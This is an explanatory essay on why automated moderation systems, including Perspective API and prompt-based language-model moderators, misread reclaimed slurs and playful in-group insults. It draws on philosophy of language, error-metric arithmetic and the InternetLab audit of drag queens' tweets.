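# How automated moderation misreads reclaimed slurs and in-group speech

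## Reclaimed slurs, in-group speech and how moderation systems score text

In May 2024 a drag performer posted a video of their show to Instagram, with a caption in which they thanked those who helped and called themself a "faggy martyr". Meta, Instagram's owner, removed the post over the slur. It restored the post only after the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raised the performer's appeal with the company, according to the Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*.

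Content moderation means deciding which posts a website hides, removes or leaves up. On large platforms, software does most of it because there are too many posts for people to read. People targeted by a slur often use the word themselves, with pride or affection, and friends in many communities trade insults for fun. Such posts can look almost exactly like abuse, and automated systems often flag them.

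Meta's written policy, *Hateful Conduct*, favored the performer. It allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way if the speaker's intention is clear. If the intention is unclear, Meta may remove the post. Much therefore depends on what a human or automated moderator can know about the speaker.

### Terms

A slur is a word that demeans people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by race, caste, gender or sexual orientation. A typical use is a stranger shouting the f-slur at two men holding hands. Meta defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation". This definition treats the word itself as harmful, so Meta's exception for empowering use has to depend on something other than the word.

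Reclaimed use is the use of a slur by members of the group it targets to express pride, affection or solidarity. In one of the five wrongly removed posts in Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), for example, a Turkish-speaking gay person filming a walk through Berlin calls themselves by a Turkish word equivalent to the f-slur. Some researchers divide reclaimed use into pride reclamation, which openly asserts the group's dignity, as on a banner at a march, and insular reclamation, which marks camaraderie within the group, as in a greeting between friends.

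An in-group speaker belongs to the group that a slur targets, and an out-group speaker does not. If a Black comedian uses the n-word in a joke on stage and a white fan types out the same joke, the comedian is an in-group speaker and the fan is an out-group speaker, even though their words may be identical.

Mock impoliteness is the use of insults that both people understand as play and that strengthen their bond. For example, one drag queen might greet another backstage with "you hideous old cow", and both would laugh. These insults need not include a slur, so a moderation system that handled every slur perfectly could still misread the greeting.

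### From post to removal

The simplest tool is a list of forbidden words. Meta keeps separate lists for different "markets", its term for regions or communities, because a word may be a slur in one country and harmless in another. As Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* described the process in 2022, regional staff collect at least 50 pieces of content containing a candidate word, study how people use it locally, and pass the material to policy teams for a decision. The lists include notes on permitted uses, such as self-reference and condemnation of the word. Matching a post against a list requires only the text, while the notes are for reviewers. If context is lacking and no permitted use is apparent, Meta errs towards treating the post as a violation, which puts reclaimed slurs posted without explanation at a disadvantage.

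Unlike a list, a trained classifier learns which patterns of words go with abusive or acceptable text. Engineers train it on many examples that annotators (people who label texts to train or test a classifier) have marked as one or the other. It then gives each new text a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find the text abusive or rude. A platform's own systems can also use pictures and account data, while an outside service has only what its customer sends, which is often just the text.

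A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score above which a system flags, hides or removes a text. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate enforcement system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a person. Coral, a commenting system for news sites, let publishers set their own threshold, with a default of 0.8. If a comment scored above the threshold, Coral warned the commenter and offered a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, Coral withheld it and put it in a moderator's queue.

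A false positive occurs when the system flags text that the rules allow, an error also called over-moderation. Missing text that the rules forbid is under-moderation. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but produces more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. In an example from the documentation for Discourse, a forum software package, the sentence "I f*****g love you man" crosses the default threshold of the standard toxicity model. The documentation therefore describes a second model, trained for severe toxicity, that does not flag the sentence.

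Some posts then go to human reviewers, who can consider a picture or a thread if the platform shows it to them. Meta's *How review teams work* notes that words with a history as racial slurs can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another, and that the company gives reviewers extra context about such words "in some cases". The same page explains that software may pass suspected bullying to people because bullying often depends on the personal relationship between those involved, which is also why mock impoliteness is hard to judge. Many posts never reach a reviewer, however. In 2023, Meta's *How technology detects violations* reported that, for most categories, software found over 90% of the content Meta acted on before any user reported it, and most removals were automatic. A user report does not guarantee human review either, because Meta also lets software act on reported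 posts.

Speakers cannot say who they are until the last step, appeal. The drag performer told the Oversight Board that they were queer and trans, that the caption was about themselves, and that posts like this one brought in bookings. The Board did not say whether software or a person had taken the post down, so the case shows that the pipeline as a whole failed, but not which part.

### Perspective API

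Much of the research on this subject tested a single classifier, Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back scores for toxicity and related attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

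The early training data included comments from the discussion pages behind Wikipedia articles. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected human labels for over 100,000 such comments. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how comments were labelled for Perspective. At least ten paid crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw then merged their ratings into one label. If only two of ten workers recognised a joke between friends, the label presumably reflected the ratings of the other eight.

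The annotators' instructions also differed from the public definition of toxicity, describing a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to drive someone away. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that under this wording rudeness alone is enough for a comment to be labelled toxic, whether or not anyone would leave. The difference is serious for in-group speech, because a crude greeting that everybody in the conversation enjoys can still meet the annotators' definition even though it doesn't meet the public one.

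By 2022 Jigsaw had replaced the early models with a larger multilingual one. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports 38 million training records, drawn from comments that customers had sent to the service and labelled by human annotators. The new model handled misspellings and mixed languages better, but it still produced a probability from the text alone, with no field for the sender, the person addressed or the earlier messages. The comedian and the fan from the example above would therefore get the same score.

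That score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive the text as toxic. Rieder and Skop stress that it does not measure severity, so a comment scored 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one scored 0.6. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw also normalised the scores against an artificial collection in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven readers in ten would object. Many researchers nevertheless used 0.7 as their cut-off, often without giving a reason.

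Because the classifier learned from patterns of words, it also picked up which words often appear alongside abuse. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that an earlier version gave a polite sentence beginning "As a Black woman" a 32% probability of toxicity, but gave the same sentence 3% when it began "As a French man". Jigsaw knew of the problem, and its engineers added Wikipedia articles containing identity words to the training data as examples of harmless text. They tested the effect by swapping 51 such words in and out of template sentences. According to Rieder and Skop, this worked well for the chosen words. It seems less likely to help with reclaimed slurs, since an encyclopedia has many neutral sentences containing "gay" but probably very few in which one friend greets another with the f-slur.

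Perspective spread widely. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* claims over 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day, and names the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal among its publishers. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Conversation AI, the research group behind the service, advised from the start against fully automated moderation because "the models make too many errors", and suggested using the scores to help human moderators choose what to review. A high score in an audit is therefore better evidence of how the classifier behaves than of how many posts any site took down.

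Jigsaw is now closing the service, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day. Jigsaw says it is doing so because AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and its own mission is moving to other challenges. It offers customers no direct help with migration.

### Policy written as a prompt

Most of the successors are language-model moderators, which judge a post against a policy either written into their prompt or learned in training. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes the change as a move from classifiers with fixed labels to systems that must interpret a policy in ordinary language each time they judge a post.

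ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, scores posts against a rule that the operator writes in plain English. The operator gives the model the rule and the post and asks whether the post breaks the rule. The model computes how probable "Yes" and "No" are as the next word, and the probability of "Yes" becomes the score. A threshold of 0.5 turns the score into a verdict. The operator can change the policy by editing the text, whereas an older classifier would have needed new labels and retraining. Not all newer systems allow this. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns scores for a fixed set of categories.

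Rules written in ordinary language leave gaps. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy forbids racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A post in which a Black writer greets a friend with the n-word arguably falls under both clauses, and the model has to choose between them. An operator can add a definition of reclaimed use to the prompt. The fuller of Chance and Chang's two prompts defines it as an expression of pride, camaraderie or shared identity among members of the community that has reclaimed the word. But applying that definition requires knowing whether the writer is a member, which the model has to infer from the post unless the operator also supplies information about the account or the thread.

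Developers have used Perspective to filter "toxic" text out of the material on which they train language models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this filtering disproportionately removed reclaimed slurs, so the newer systems had fewer chances to learn the usage that Perspective misjudged. They rely on earlier studies and did not test this themselves, so the mechanism is plausible, but they have not established how large its effect is.

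Platforms are moving in this direction anyway. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, announces a phased shift to more advanced AI systems and claims that they understand more slang and more "niche subcultures". It reports early results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but Meta offers no comparable figures for reclaimed slurs. To catch impersonators, the software weighs profile details and posting patterns, which shows that a platform can use account information in moderation decisions.

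### Measuring the errors

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and it can hide frequent errors on one kind of post. In an invented set of 100 posts, 30 use a slur to attack someone, 10 use the same slur in a reclaimed sense, and 60 contain no slur and break no rule.

| Kind of post | Posts | Flagged | Left up | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur as attack | 30 | 27 | 3 | 90% |
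| Reclaimed slur | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| No slur, permissible | 60 | 3 | 57 | 95% |
| All posts | 100 | 38 | 62 | 86% |

The system classifies 86 of 100 posts correctly but wrongly flags eight of the ten reclaimed uses. Its false positive rate, the share of permissible posts that it flags, is 11 out of 70, or about 16%. For the reclaimed posts alone, the rate is 80%. A vendor could truthfully publish the overall rate even though users in the affected group experience a much higher one.

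F1 combines precision and recall for a chosen category, here abuse. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive (27 of 38), and recall is the share of abusive posts that the system flags (27 of 30). F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low and comes to 0.79 here. The score depends on which category is chosen. Chance and Chang, for instance, calculate F1 for reclaimed use, so a system that never recognises a reclaimed post gets 0 however much abuse it catches.

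About 59% of the posts in Chance and Chang's collection are reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have an accuracy of about 0.59. Chance-corrected agreement measures adjust for matches like these. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels and equals $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha instead compares observed with expected disagreement, and can be used when many annotators have each labelled only some of the texts. For both measures, 0 is chance agreement, 1 is full agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance.

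Kappa for the table is 0.69, which many readers would accept as decent. If we drop the sixty posts without a slur and keep the system's decisions on the other forty, accuracy falls to 72.5%, slightly below the 75% that a program would reach by flagging everything. F1 with reclaimed use as the target is 0.27, and kappa falls to 0.12.

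## What linguistics and philosophy say about who can use a slur without insult

A moderation system may misjudge reclaimed slurs because it is badly trained, or because the text it receives doesn't show whether the slur is an insult, in which case more training would not help. The answer depends on what changes when an in-group speaker uses a slur without insulting anyone, and philosophers of language disagree about that. *Call me by my name* (Bianchi, 2024) lists five competing theories. For moderation, the main dispute is whether the difference lies in the speaker's attitude, the word's meaning, or a social ban that applies only to some speakers.

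### Reclamation as an echo

Claudia Bianchi defends the first answer, which she put forward in 2014. She argues that in-group speakers echo the way bigots use a slur and make clear that they reject the contempt in it. Linguists call this an echoic use, and it is familiar from irony. If a friend promises lovely weather for a picnic and it pours, you might say "lovely weather" to show what you think of the promise. On Bianchi's account, the slur itself keeps its old meaning.

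Jusińska (2021), in *Slur Reclamation*, discusses Bianchi's main example. Two gay friends, Al and Bob, are talking about a new colleague, Tom, and Al says he is sure that Tom is an f-slur. Al asserts that he is sure Tom is gay. He also echoes the social norm that gay people deserve derision, and he distances himself from it.

Bob understands this because he knows that Al is gay. According to Bianchi, such irony works only if listeners can clearly tell that the speaker rejects the insult, and membership of the group is strong evidence that he does. A straight colleague might reject the insult just as sincerely, but a person at the next table couldn't know that. Bianchi allows exceptions for selected outsiders in controlled settings, such as academics who write about queer theory.

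If Al types his remark instead, a text-only system receives a sentence applying a slur to an absent third person. Bianchi's later work describes this as the typical form of propaganda, where the speaker invites listeners to share a contempt for the group. Slurs addressed to "you" are the typical form of direct attack, but some friends also greet each other this way, so grammar is a poor guide to attitude. In conversation, people show their attitude through intonation and facial expression. Much of that is lost in writing, though a writer can replace some of it with an emoji or an explicit joke about bigots. If the echoic account is right, a text-only system should do best on posts whose writers spell out their attitude, and worst on messages between people who know each other well enough to leave it unstated.

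### Reclamation as a second meaning

In *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020), Robin Jeshion argues that reclamation changes a slur's meaning, and does so in different ways for different words. During the change, which may take decades, the slur has two related meanings at once (polysemy), as "mouth" does for a face and a river.

Jusińska describes four stages of reclamation. At first the slur has only its old conventions. Then a few people use it in a new way, sometimes to change attitudes. Others imitate them. Eventually the new use becomes a convention, which either exists alongside the old one or replaces it.

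Pride and insular reclamation differ at the second stage. In pride reclamation, members sincerely present the word to everyone as a fitting name for the group. The flyer "Queers Read This", which activists handed out at New York's 1990 Pride parade, urged its readers to take up the word as a form of resistance. Insular reclamation starts with irony, much as Bianchi describes, but the irony wears off with repetition. The word then becomes what Jeshion calls a "social deictic". A deictic is a word like "I" or "here", whose reference depends on who says it and where. On this view, the reclaimed n-word points to a bond between the speaker and the listener.

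This explains why outsiders may use some reclaimed words and not others. The group publicly presented "queer" as a fitting name for itself, and so tacitly authorised everyone else to use it. Nobody offered outsiders the n-word in that way, and its reclaimed use expresses solidarity in the face of discrimination that outsiders have not experienced.

Software can usually handle polysemy. A language model can distinguish the two meanings of "bank" because "loan" tends to appear near one and "river" near the other. Pride reclamation provides similar clues because speakers surround the word with statements of pride, and by the end of the process it matters less who is speaking. With insular reclamation, a friend's greeting and a stranger's taunt may have identical wording. Training data can also become outdated. According to Jusińska, people kept using "queer" as an insult while activists were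 reclaiming it, so a classifier trained on text from those years would learn a mixture of uses that no longer matched usage a decade later.

The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore objected that, on theories of this sort, everybody should be able to use a slur once it has acquired a harmless second meaning, just as anybody can say "bank". Jeshion can answer that the insular meaning is a claim to shared experience, which an outsider cannot truthfully make. Cepollaro (2017), in *Let's Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry*, replies that the difficulty is only apparent and that it gives no reason to build a complicated meaning into reclaimed slurs. *Slur Reclamation and the polysemy/homonymy distinction* treats a reclaimed slur's two meanings as homonyms, like the two senses of "bat", because competition between homonyms would explain why the new meaning displaces the old.

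Jusińska argues that Bianchi and Jeshion are describing parts of one process. It starts with ironic echoes of the slur, and the new meaning becomes conventional once enough people have imitated them. This seems right to me about how "queer" changed, but it makes moderation difficult because a word may still be an ironic echo for one speaker when it is already an ordinary name for another.

### Reclamation as an exemption from a ban

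Anderson and Lepore proposed in 2013 that slurs offend because saying them breaks a taboo, whatever the words mean. They recommended that people stop using or even mentioning slurs until the offence fades. If they are right, reclamation need not change the word, because in-group speakers are exempt from the ban.

Their best evidence is that slurs still offend in sentences where a word's meaning normally has no effect. The sentence "'Italian' has seven letters" is not about Italians, but a sentence that counts the letters of a slur can still make readers wince. Bianchi cites an experiment she ran with two colleagues, in which people found speakers who reported someone else's slur less offensive than speakers who used one, but still somewhat offensive.

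A list of forbidden words nearly puts this theory into practice, since it checks only whether a word occurs. But it can't apply the exemption, which depends on who is speaking, because it contains no information about speakers.

Lepore has since abandoned the view. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, argue that a slur's sting comes from its spelling and sound, which carry associations built up over a long history. They point out that innocent words can sting by accident. In an Australian advertisement for Krispy Kreme, doughnuts replaced two letters of "congratulations", which made part of the word look like a racial slur. The company withdrew the advertisement and apologised. A theory about taboo words has trouble explaining this case, because nobody had used the slur.

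The argument also bears on the n-word, which many Black speakers pronounce and spell without the final r. Stojnić and Lepore note that people disagree about which form in-group speakers may use, which would make little sense if the offence came from the word regardless of its form. A classifier can detect spelling, so the form without the r is useful evidence of in-group use. But it isn't a safe rule, because outsiders can type either form, and both are offensive when they do.

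Stojnić and Lepore also separate how much a word stings from whether its speaker did anything wrong. Moderation systems easily confuse the two. Perspective's toxicity score, for instance, estimates how readers will react, whereas Meta's policy depends on whether the writer was attacking someone or using the word in an empowering way. A high score for a reclaimed slur could accurately predict readers' discomfort and still be a bad reason to remove the post.

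### Membership is not the whole test

Knowing who is speaking may not be enough to identify a reclaimed slur, even though all three accounts give in-group speakers a special position. In *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022) argue that outsiders also reclaim slurs successfully in some special circumstances, and they regard the usual restriction to in-group speakers as an approximation. Jeshion is stricter, at least about how reclamation begins, because she holds that only the targeted group can start it.

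Members of a group can also use slurs to insult each other. A gay man can use the f-slur to humiliate another gay man. Bianchi discusses "Oreo" and "coconut", which people use to attack members of their own group for supposedly behaving like white people. She also quotes the philosophers Cassie Herbert and Quill Kukla, who warn that communities have no stable rules about who may use a reclaimed word or how. A moderation system with information about every author's identity would have much better evidence than one with none, but it would still make mistakes.

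### Play insults

Friends can also insult each other without using a slur. In 1996, the linguist Jonathan Culpeper defined this mock impoliteness as impoliteness that stays on the surface. Geoffrey Leech had explained in 1983 that people are polite to those they don't know well, so obvious rudeness can show that two people are close.

In 1972, William Labov analysed the ritual insults of Black adolescents in Harlem. The boys traded outrageous claims, often about one another's mothers, and an audience judged the results. Labov's central observation was that a ritual insult must be something everyone knows to be untrue, and the proper response is a better insult. If the charge might be true, the target tends to deny it or make excuses, and the exchange becomes personal.

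Stephen Murray described contests of wit among gay men in *The Art of Gay Insulting* (1979). Sean McKinnon's 2017 study of drag queens backstage examined "reading", the practice of wittily exposing another person's flaws. The queens valued it partly because it helped them build a thick skin for a hostile world. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes started from this research when they audited Perspective in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021). Reading often exaggerates a real flaw, so untruth is a less reliable sign of play in reading than in the contests Labov studied.

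In an invented exchange backstage, one drag queen tells another that her wig died in 1987 and nobody had the heart to bury it. The second replies that the wig still gets more dates than the first queen does, and everyone in the room laughs.

Several things mark this as play. Both speakers are drag queens who know the custom. The charge is absurd, since wigs don't die. The second queen answers with a similar insult instead of defending her wig, which shows that she has accepted the game. The others' laughter confirms that they also heard the exchange as play.

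These cues are convincing because they occur together, and any of them can mislead on its own. Crowds laugh at victims, and people in real quarrels also trade insults. An insult that is literally untrue can still be hostile, as when propagandists in Rwanda, in Bianchi's account, called Tutsi people "cockroaches" before the 1994 genocide.

Online, these cues rarely arrive together. If a platform scores the remark about the wig when the first queen posts it, neither the reply nor the laughter exists yet. The system could wait for them, but real abuse would then stay up longer. Even after the reply arrives, a service that receives one comment at a time cannot connect it to the remark. The comments also often do not show that the speakers belong to the same group, though their profiles may make it obvious.

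### The limit on text-only rules

An invented example can help quantify what is missing. People post the same sentence, containing a slur, 100 times. In 80 cases an in-group speaker is greeting a friend, and in 20 an outsider is insulting someone. The platform permits the greetings and forbids the insults.

A fixed rule that reads only the text must treat all 100 posts alike. Leaving them up makes 20 errors, and removing them makes 80. Choosing at random does not help. If the system removes each post with probability $q$, the expected number of errors is

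$$80q + 20(1-q) = 20 + 60q,$$

which is never below 20. A larger model or a better set of labels could not improve on this, because the posts contain no difference for it to learn.

More generally, if a share $p$ of the posts with a given text are abusive, any rule that uses only the text must have an error rate of at least the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ on those posts. For most texts this minimum is close to zero. A detailed death threat, for example, is almost never meant as a friendly greeting. The minimum is high only for texts that are common both as abuse and among friends.

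Leaving everything up makes the fewest errors here, but a platform may consider some errors worse than others. Let $W$ be the cost of a wrongful removal and $M$ the cost of a missed insult. Leaving the posts up costs $20M$, and removing them costs $80W$. Removal is cheaper when

$$20M > 80W, \quad \text{that is, when } M > 4W.$$

A missed insult must therefore count more than four times as much as a wrongful removal. For any text, the same reasoning gives $pM > (1-p)W$, which rearranges to

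$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}.$$

The fraction on the right is the removal threshold. If both errors are equally bad, it is 0.5, and the platform should remove a text only when more than half of its uses are abusive. If a missed insult is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold falls to 0.2. That is the share of insults in the example, so the two rules do equal harm.

A site's Perspective threshold doesn't show how the site weighs wrongful removals against missed insults. Coral's default threshold of 0.8 would imply that a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed insult only if the score were the probability that a post breaks the rules, and Perspective's score is not. Coral's first step was also milder than removal, since it asked the commenter to rewrite the post.

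A system with extra information can do better than this limit. Suppose the 100 posts come from a forum for the group, and the same sentence also appears 100 times in replies to strangers, where the proportions are reversed, with 20 greetings and 80 insults. A system that cannot tell the two places apart has 100 greetings and 100 insults to judge, and it makes 100 errors whether it removes everything or nothing. If it knows where each post appeared, it can leave the forum posts up and remove the replies, which reduces its errors to 40 without any information about individual speakers.

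### Harm from reclaimed slurs

Many people dispute the calculation's assumption that a reclaimed slur does no harm if it stays up. Someone who heard the f-slur during a beating may not want to read it in a friend's greeting, and strangers who see the greeting may conclude that the word is acceptable. Some people therefore favour banning slurs on a platform no matter who writes them.

Some evidence supports the worry that reclaimed slurs can still do harm. *Don't you know that you're toxic?*, the abstract of a linguistics talk, reports an experiment on how people process reclaimed slurs, which found that reclamation substantially weakened their derogatory force but did not remove it. PsyPost's *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* describes research in which reclaimed homophobic language distressed minority listeners and made prejudice seem more normal to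 majority observers. Bianchi cites older experiments in which people who overheard an ethnic slur judged the targeted group more harshly. She presents these as evidence about derogatory uses, so they may not apply to a greeting between friends.

By contrast, in experiments by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, which Bianchi also cites, people who applied a slur to themselves felt more powerful, and the word seemed less negative afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *To reclaim a slur or reject it* covers research that compared saying "I am X" with saying "I am not X". Saying "I am X" weakened the word more, but observers found the speaker less likeable and less suitable for a job or promotion. Reclaiming a slur may therefore benefit the whole group but disadvantage the speaker.

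One reply is that a reclaimed use can cause harm without being an attack. *The successes of reclamation* (2023) distinguishes two ways reclamation can succeed. A use is felicitous if it counts as part of the practice of reclaiming the word, and accomplished if it achieves the aims of that practice, such as pride or solidarity. A greeting that upsets a friend may be felicitous but not accomplished. Under a policy that permits reclaimed use, whether a post stays up should depend on whether the use is felicitous.

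That reply defends the exception in the policy but does not make the harm disappear. It can go into the calculation instead. If each reclaimed post that stays up does harm $h$, leaving all 100 posts up costs $20M + 80h$, and removal is cheaper when

$$M > 4(W-h).$$

If the harm $h$ is half as bad as a wrongful removal, removing the posts becomes the better rule once a missed insult counts twice as much as a wrongful removal, rather than four times. If the harm is as bad as a wrongful removal, no case remains for leaving the posts up. The size of $h$ presumably depends on the audience, since a greeting with few unwilling readers in a private group may have thousands on a public feed. It also varies among group members. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators from the targeted groups often disagreed about whether such posts were hateful.

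### Predictions and measurements

These theories make testable predictions. On Jeshion's account, classifiers should make fewer errors on "queer" than on the n-word, even with equal training on both, because reclaiming a word through pride leaves more evidence in the text. Bianchi's account implies that a system should recognise a reclaimed use more easily when the author clearly states that they belong to the group, and that explicitly rejecting bigotry should help even when the author's identity is unknown. If Stojnić and Lepore are right, changing a slur's spelling should change readers' reactions even when the rest of the sentence stays the same.

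A failed prediction would not necessarily refute the theory, since a model might receive the right evidence and not use it. Only tests on real systems can show whether a language model's verdict changes when the input includes the fact that the author is gay, or depends on the slur alone.

A theory cannot supply the 80 and the 20 either. Those proportions depend on the word, the people who use it and the platform, so researchers have to measure them in samples that include the posts a platform removed. Otherwise, the total will leave out the greetings that the system deleted. The values of $W$ and $M$ are even harder to determine. Surveys can record how people weigh a wrongful removal against a missed insult, but a platform must decide whose answer to follow when people disagree.

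## The audit that compared drag queens with white nationalists

In 2019, researchers at InternetLab, a research centre in São Paulo, ran the tweets of well-known drag queens through Perspective, which rated many of the drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists. Dias Oliva and colleagues published the full study in the journal *Sexuality & Culture* in 2021. The study is probably the best-known evidence that automated moderation misreads in-group speech, and people often cite it for things it did not measure.

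### Accounts and tweets

If drag queens use mock impoliteness to help each other cope with hostility, a classifier that analyzes only the words should misclassify it as hostile. Testing this required many public examples of such speech, so the researchers chose the verified Twitter accounts of 80 former contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, an American television competition for drag performers. For comparison, they chose politicians such as Donald Trump and white nationalists such as David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan.

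Perspective cannot score pictures or bare links, so the analysis covered only text, all of it in English. The collection contained roughly 114,000 tweets. Perspective gave each tweet a toxicity score, and the researchers averaged the scores for each account.

Drag queens wrote nearly all of these tweets. According to press reports on the study, 3,925 tweets were about 3.7% of the performers' total, which implies a total of about 106,000, or 1,300 per performer. Everyone else combined would then have written about 8,000. That is enough to estimate the average for a few accounts, but a few accounts are weak evidence about white nationalists in general, because each person has their own style.

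### The averages

The drag queens' average scores ranged from about 0.17 to 0.38 in InternetLab's 2019 results, while the white nationalists' ranged from about 0.21 to 0.29. Trump's average was about 0.22. The drag queens' range extended further at both ends, so some of them scored above every white nationalist in the sample and some scored below all of them.

Comparing the highest average in each group is not very informative, because there were 80 drag queens and only four white nationalists. If the two groups did not differ in how they write, the highest average would still belong to a drag queen 80 times out of 84, or about 95% of the time, and so would the lowest. The number of drag queens who scored above the white nationalists is more informative, and Dias Oliva and colleagues report that a significant number did.

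An average also doesn't show how the scores are spread, which matters because a platform applies its threshold to single tweets. In an invented example, one person posts 100 tweets, of which 20 score 0.9 and 80 score 0.1, for an average of 0.26. Another person posts 100 tweets that all score 0.28. With a threshold of 0.8, the first person loses 20 tweets and the second loses none, despite having the higher average. An account average of 0.38 could come from constant mild rudeness or from a minority of tweets that a site would certainly flag, and telling which requires the individual scores.

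### Words on their own

InternetLab also scored individual words that are common in drag queens' tweets. The b-word received about 0.98 and the f-slur about 0.92. "Gay" received 0.76, "lesbian" 0.61 and "queer" 0.51.

The scores for the b-word and the f-slur would surprise few people, but the score for "gay" is harder to defend, since it is the ordinary word for what many of these performers are. Jigsaw could reply that a comment consisting only of "gay" is often a taunt, and that Perspective would have scored it lower in a friendly sentence. So the test shows that the classifier associated the word with abuse, but not how much the word added to the score of a real tweet.

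Tests of full sentences on an earlier version gave similar results. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in August 2017, "I am a gay woman" scored 0.66 and "I am a black woman" scored 0.85. Replacing "gay woman" with a slur for lesbians lowered the score to 0.60.

In InternetLab's test, the slur "queer" scored lower than the polite word "gay", which seems odd. The reason is probably that the training comments included many uses of "gay" as an insult. Children and internet commenters used it that way for decades, whereas a rarer slur would have given the classifier fewer examples to learn from. If so, a drag queen who avoided every slur could still have raised her score by mentioning that she was gay.

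### Reading individual tweets

The researchers also read high-scoring tweets and found cases where conventionally offensive words had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech. This is their main evidence that the high scores were mistakes, since a high average would be correct if the performers were harassing people.

The tweet that the press quoted most often scored 95.98%. In it, a performer says she is Black, gay, a man and a drag queen, and tells anyone who thinks that isn't enough to f*** off. Tweets by white nationalists in the same coverage scored between 7% and 22%. One claimed that the major races differ in brain volume and average IQ.

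The performer's tweet is an awkward example of mock impoliteness because she really does want bigots to go away, and a reader could reasonably call it rude. But it shows no contempt for a group defined by race or sexuality. The claim about brain volume is full of such contempt, though it contains no rude words.

No threshold could have worked for both tweets. The racist tweet scored 0.22, so a site would have had to set its threshold below that to catch it, and would then have flagged the performer as well. A site with a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged the performer and left the racist tweet up. Unlike the averages, this argument does not depend on how many accounts were in each group. But two tweets cannot show how often such reversals happen, and the researchers chose their examples after seeing the scores.

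### Hidden tweets and removed tweets

Based on their Perspective scores, 3,925 of the drag queens' tweets would have been hidden at one setting of Tune, a Chrome extension that Jigsaw launched in March 2019. Tune hides comments on Twitter, Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Disqus if Perspective scores them too high. Readers choose how much to see with a dial like a volume control. According to 9to5Google, its settings run from hiding everything, through "low", "medium", "loud" and "blaring", to showing everything.

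Tune hides tweets only in the browsers of people who have installed it, and everyone else can still read them. Its Chrome store page lists only about 1,000 users. The finding that it would hide 3.7% of the drag queens' tweets also needs a comparison. If the same setting had hidden as large a share of tweets by stand-up comedians or football fans, that would be evidence that Perspective gives high toxicity scores to swearing in general. About 96% of the drag queens' tweets would have remained visible, which is hard to guess from headlines about drag queens being more toxic than white nationalists.

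Engadget's *Alphabet's AI-powered Chrome extension hides toxic comments* (2019) reported Jigsaw's admission at launch that Tune might hide inoffensive comments. Jigsaw's *Tune (experimental)* repeats this, adds that the extension also misses some toxic comments, and invites readers to report whether it should have hidden a comment. It also advises direct targets of harassment against using Tune, because they may need to see threats to stay safe. These warnings are reasonable for a reading aid, but they do not address whether the errors affect some groups more than others. Readers unfamiliar with drag humour are also unlikely to correct Tune's mistakes about drag queens.

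Some later articles treated the toxicity scores as evidence of removals. Leiden Science Magazine's *AI* cites the same three researchers for the statement that drag queens are "the most-banned demographic on Twitter". The audit could not have shown this, because it did not count bans. Leiden University's interview *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020) is more cautious. It says that automatic blocking can inadvertently affect LGBTQ people, but its headline asserts a difference in exposure that a toxicity score can't establish.

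Dias Oliva and colleagues wrote that automated analysis may reinforce the harmful biases it is supposed to fight if it ignores the social function of mock impoliteness. The possibility was worth taking seriously because Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day in the year their article appeared, according to Jigsaw (2021). That figure doesn't show how many requests led to a deletion, or how many came from sites where drag queens post.

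### Missing labels

The audit's comparison relies on what readers already know about the people tweeting, because nobody independently labelled their tweets as harmful or harmless. For example, a low score for David Duke looks like a mistake because he led the Klan.

Later events support that judgment of the accounts. Dias Oliva and colleagues cite news reports that Twitter permanently banned Duke in 2020, and that YouTube banned him and two other white nationalists, Richard Spencer and Stefan Molyneux, for hate speech the same year. Both companies evidently judged Duke differently than his toxicity score would have suggested.

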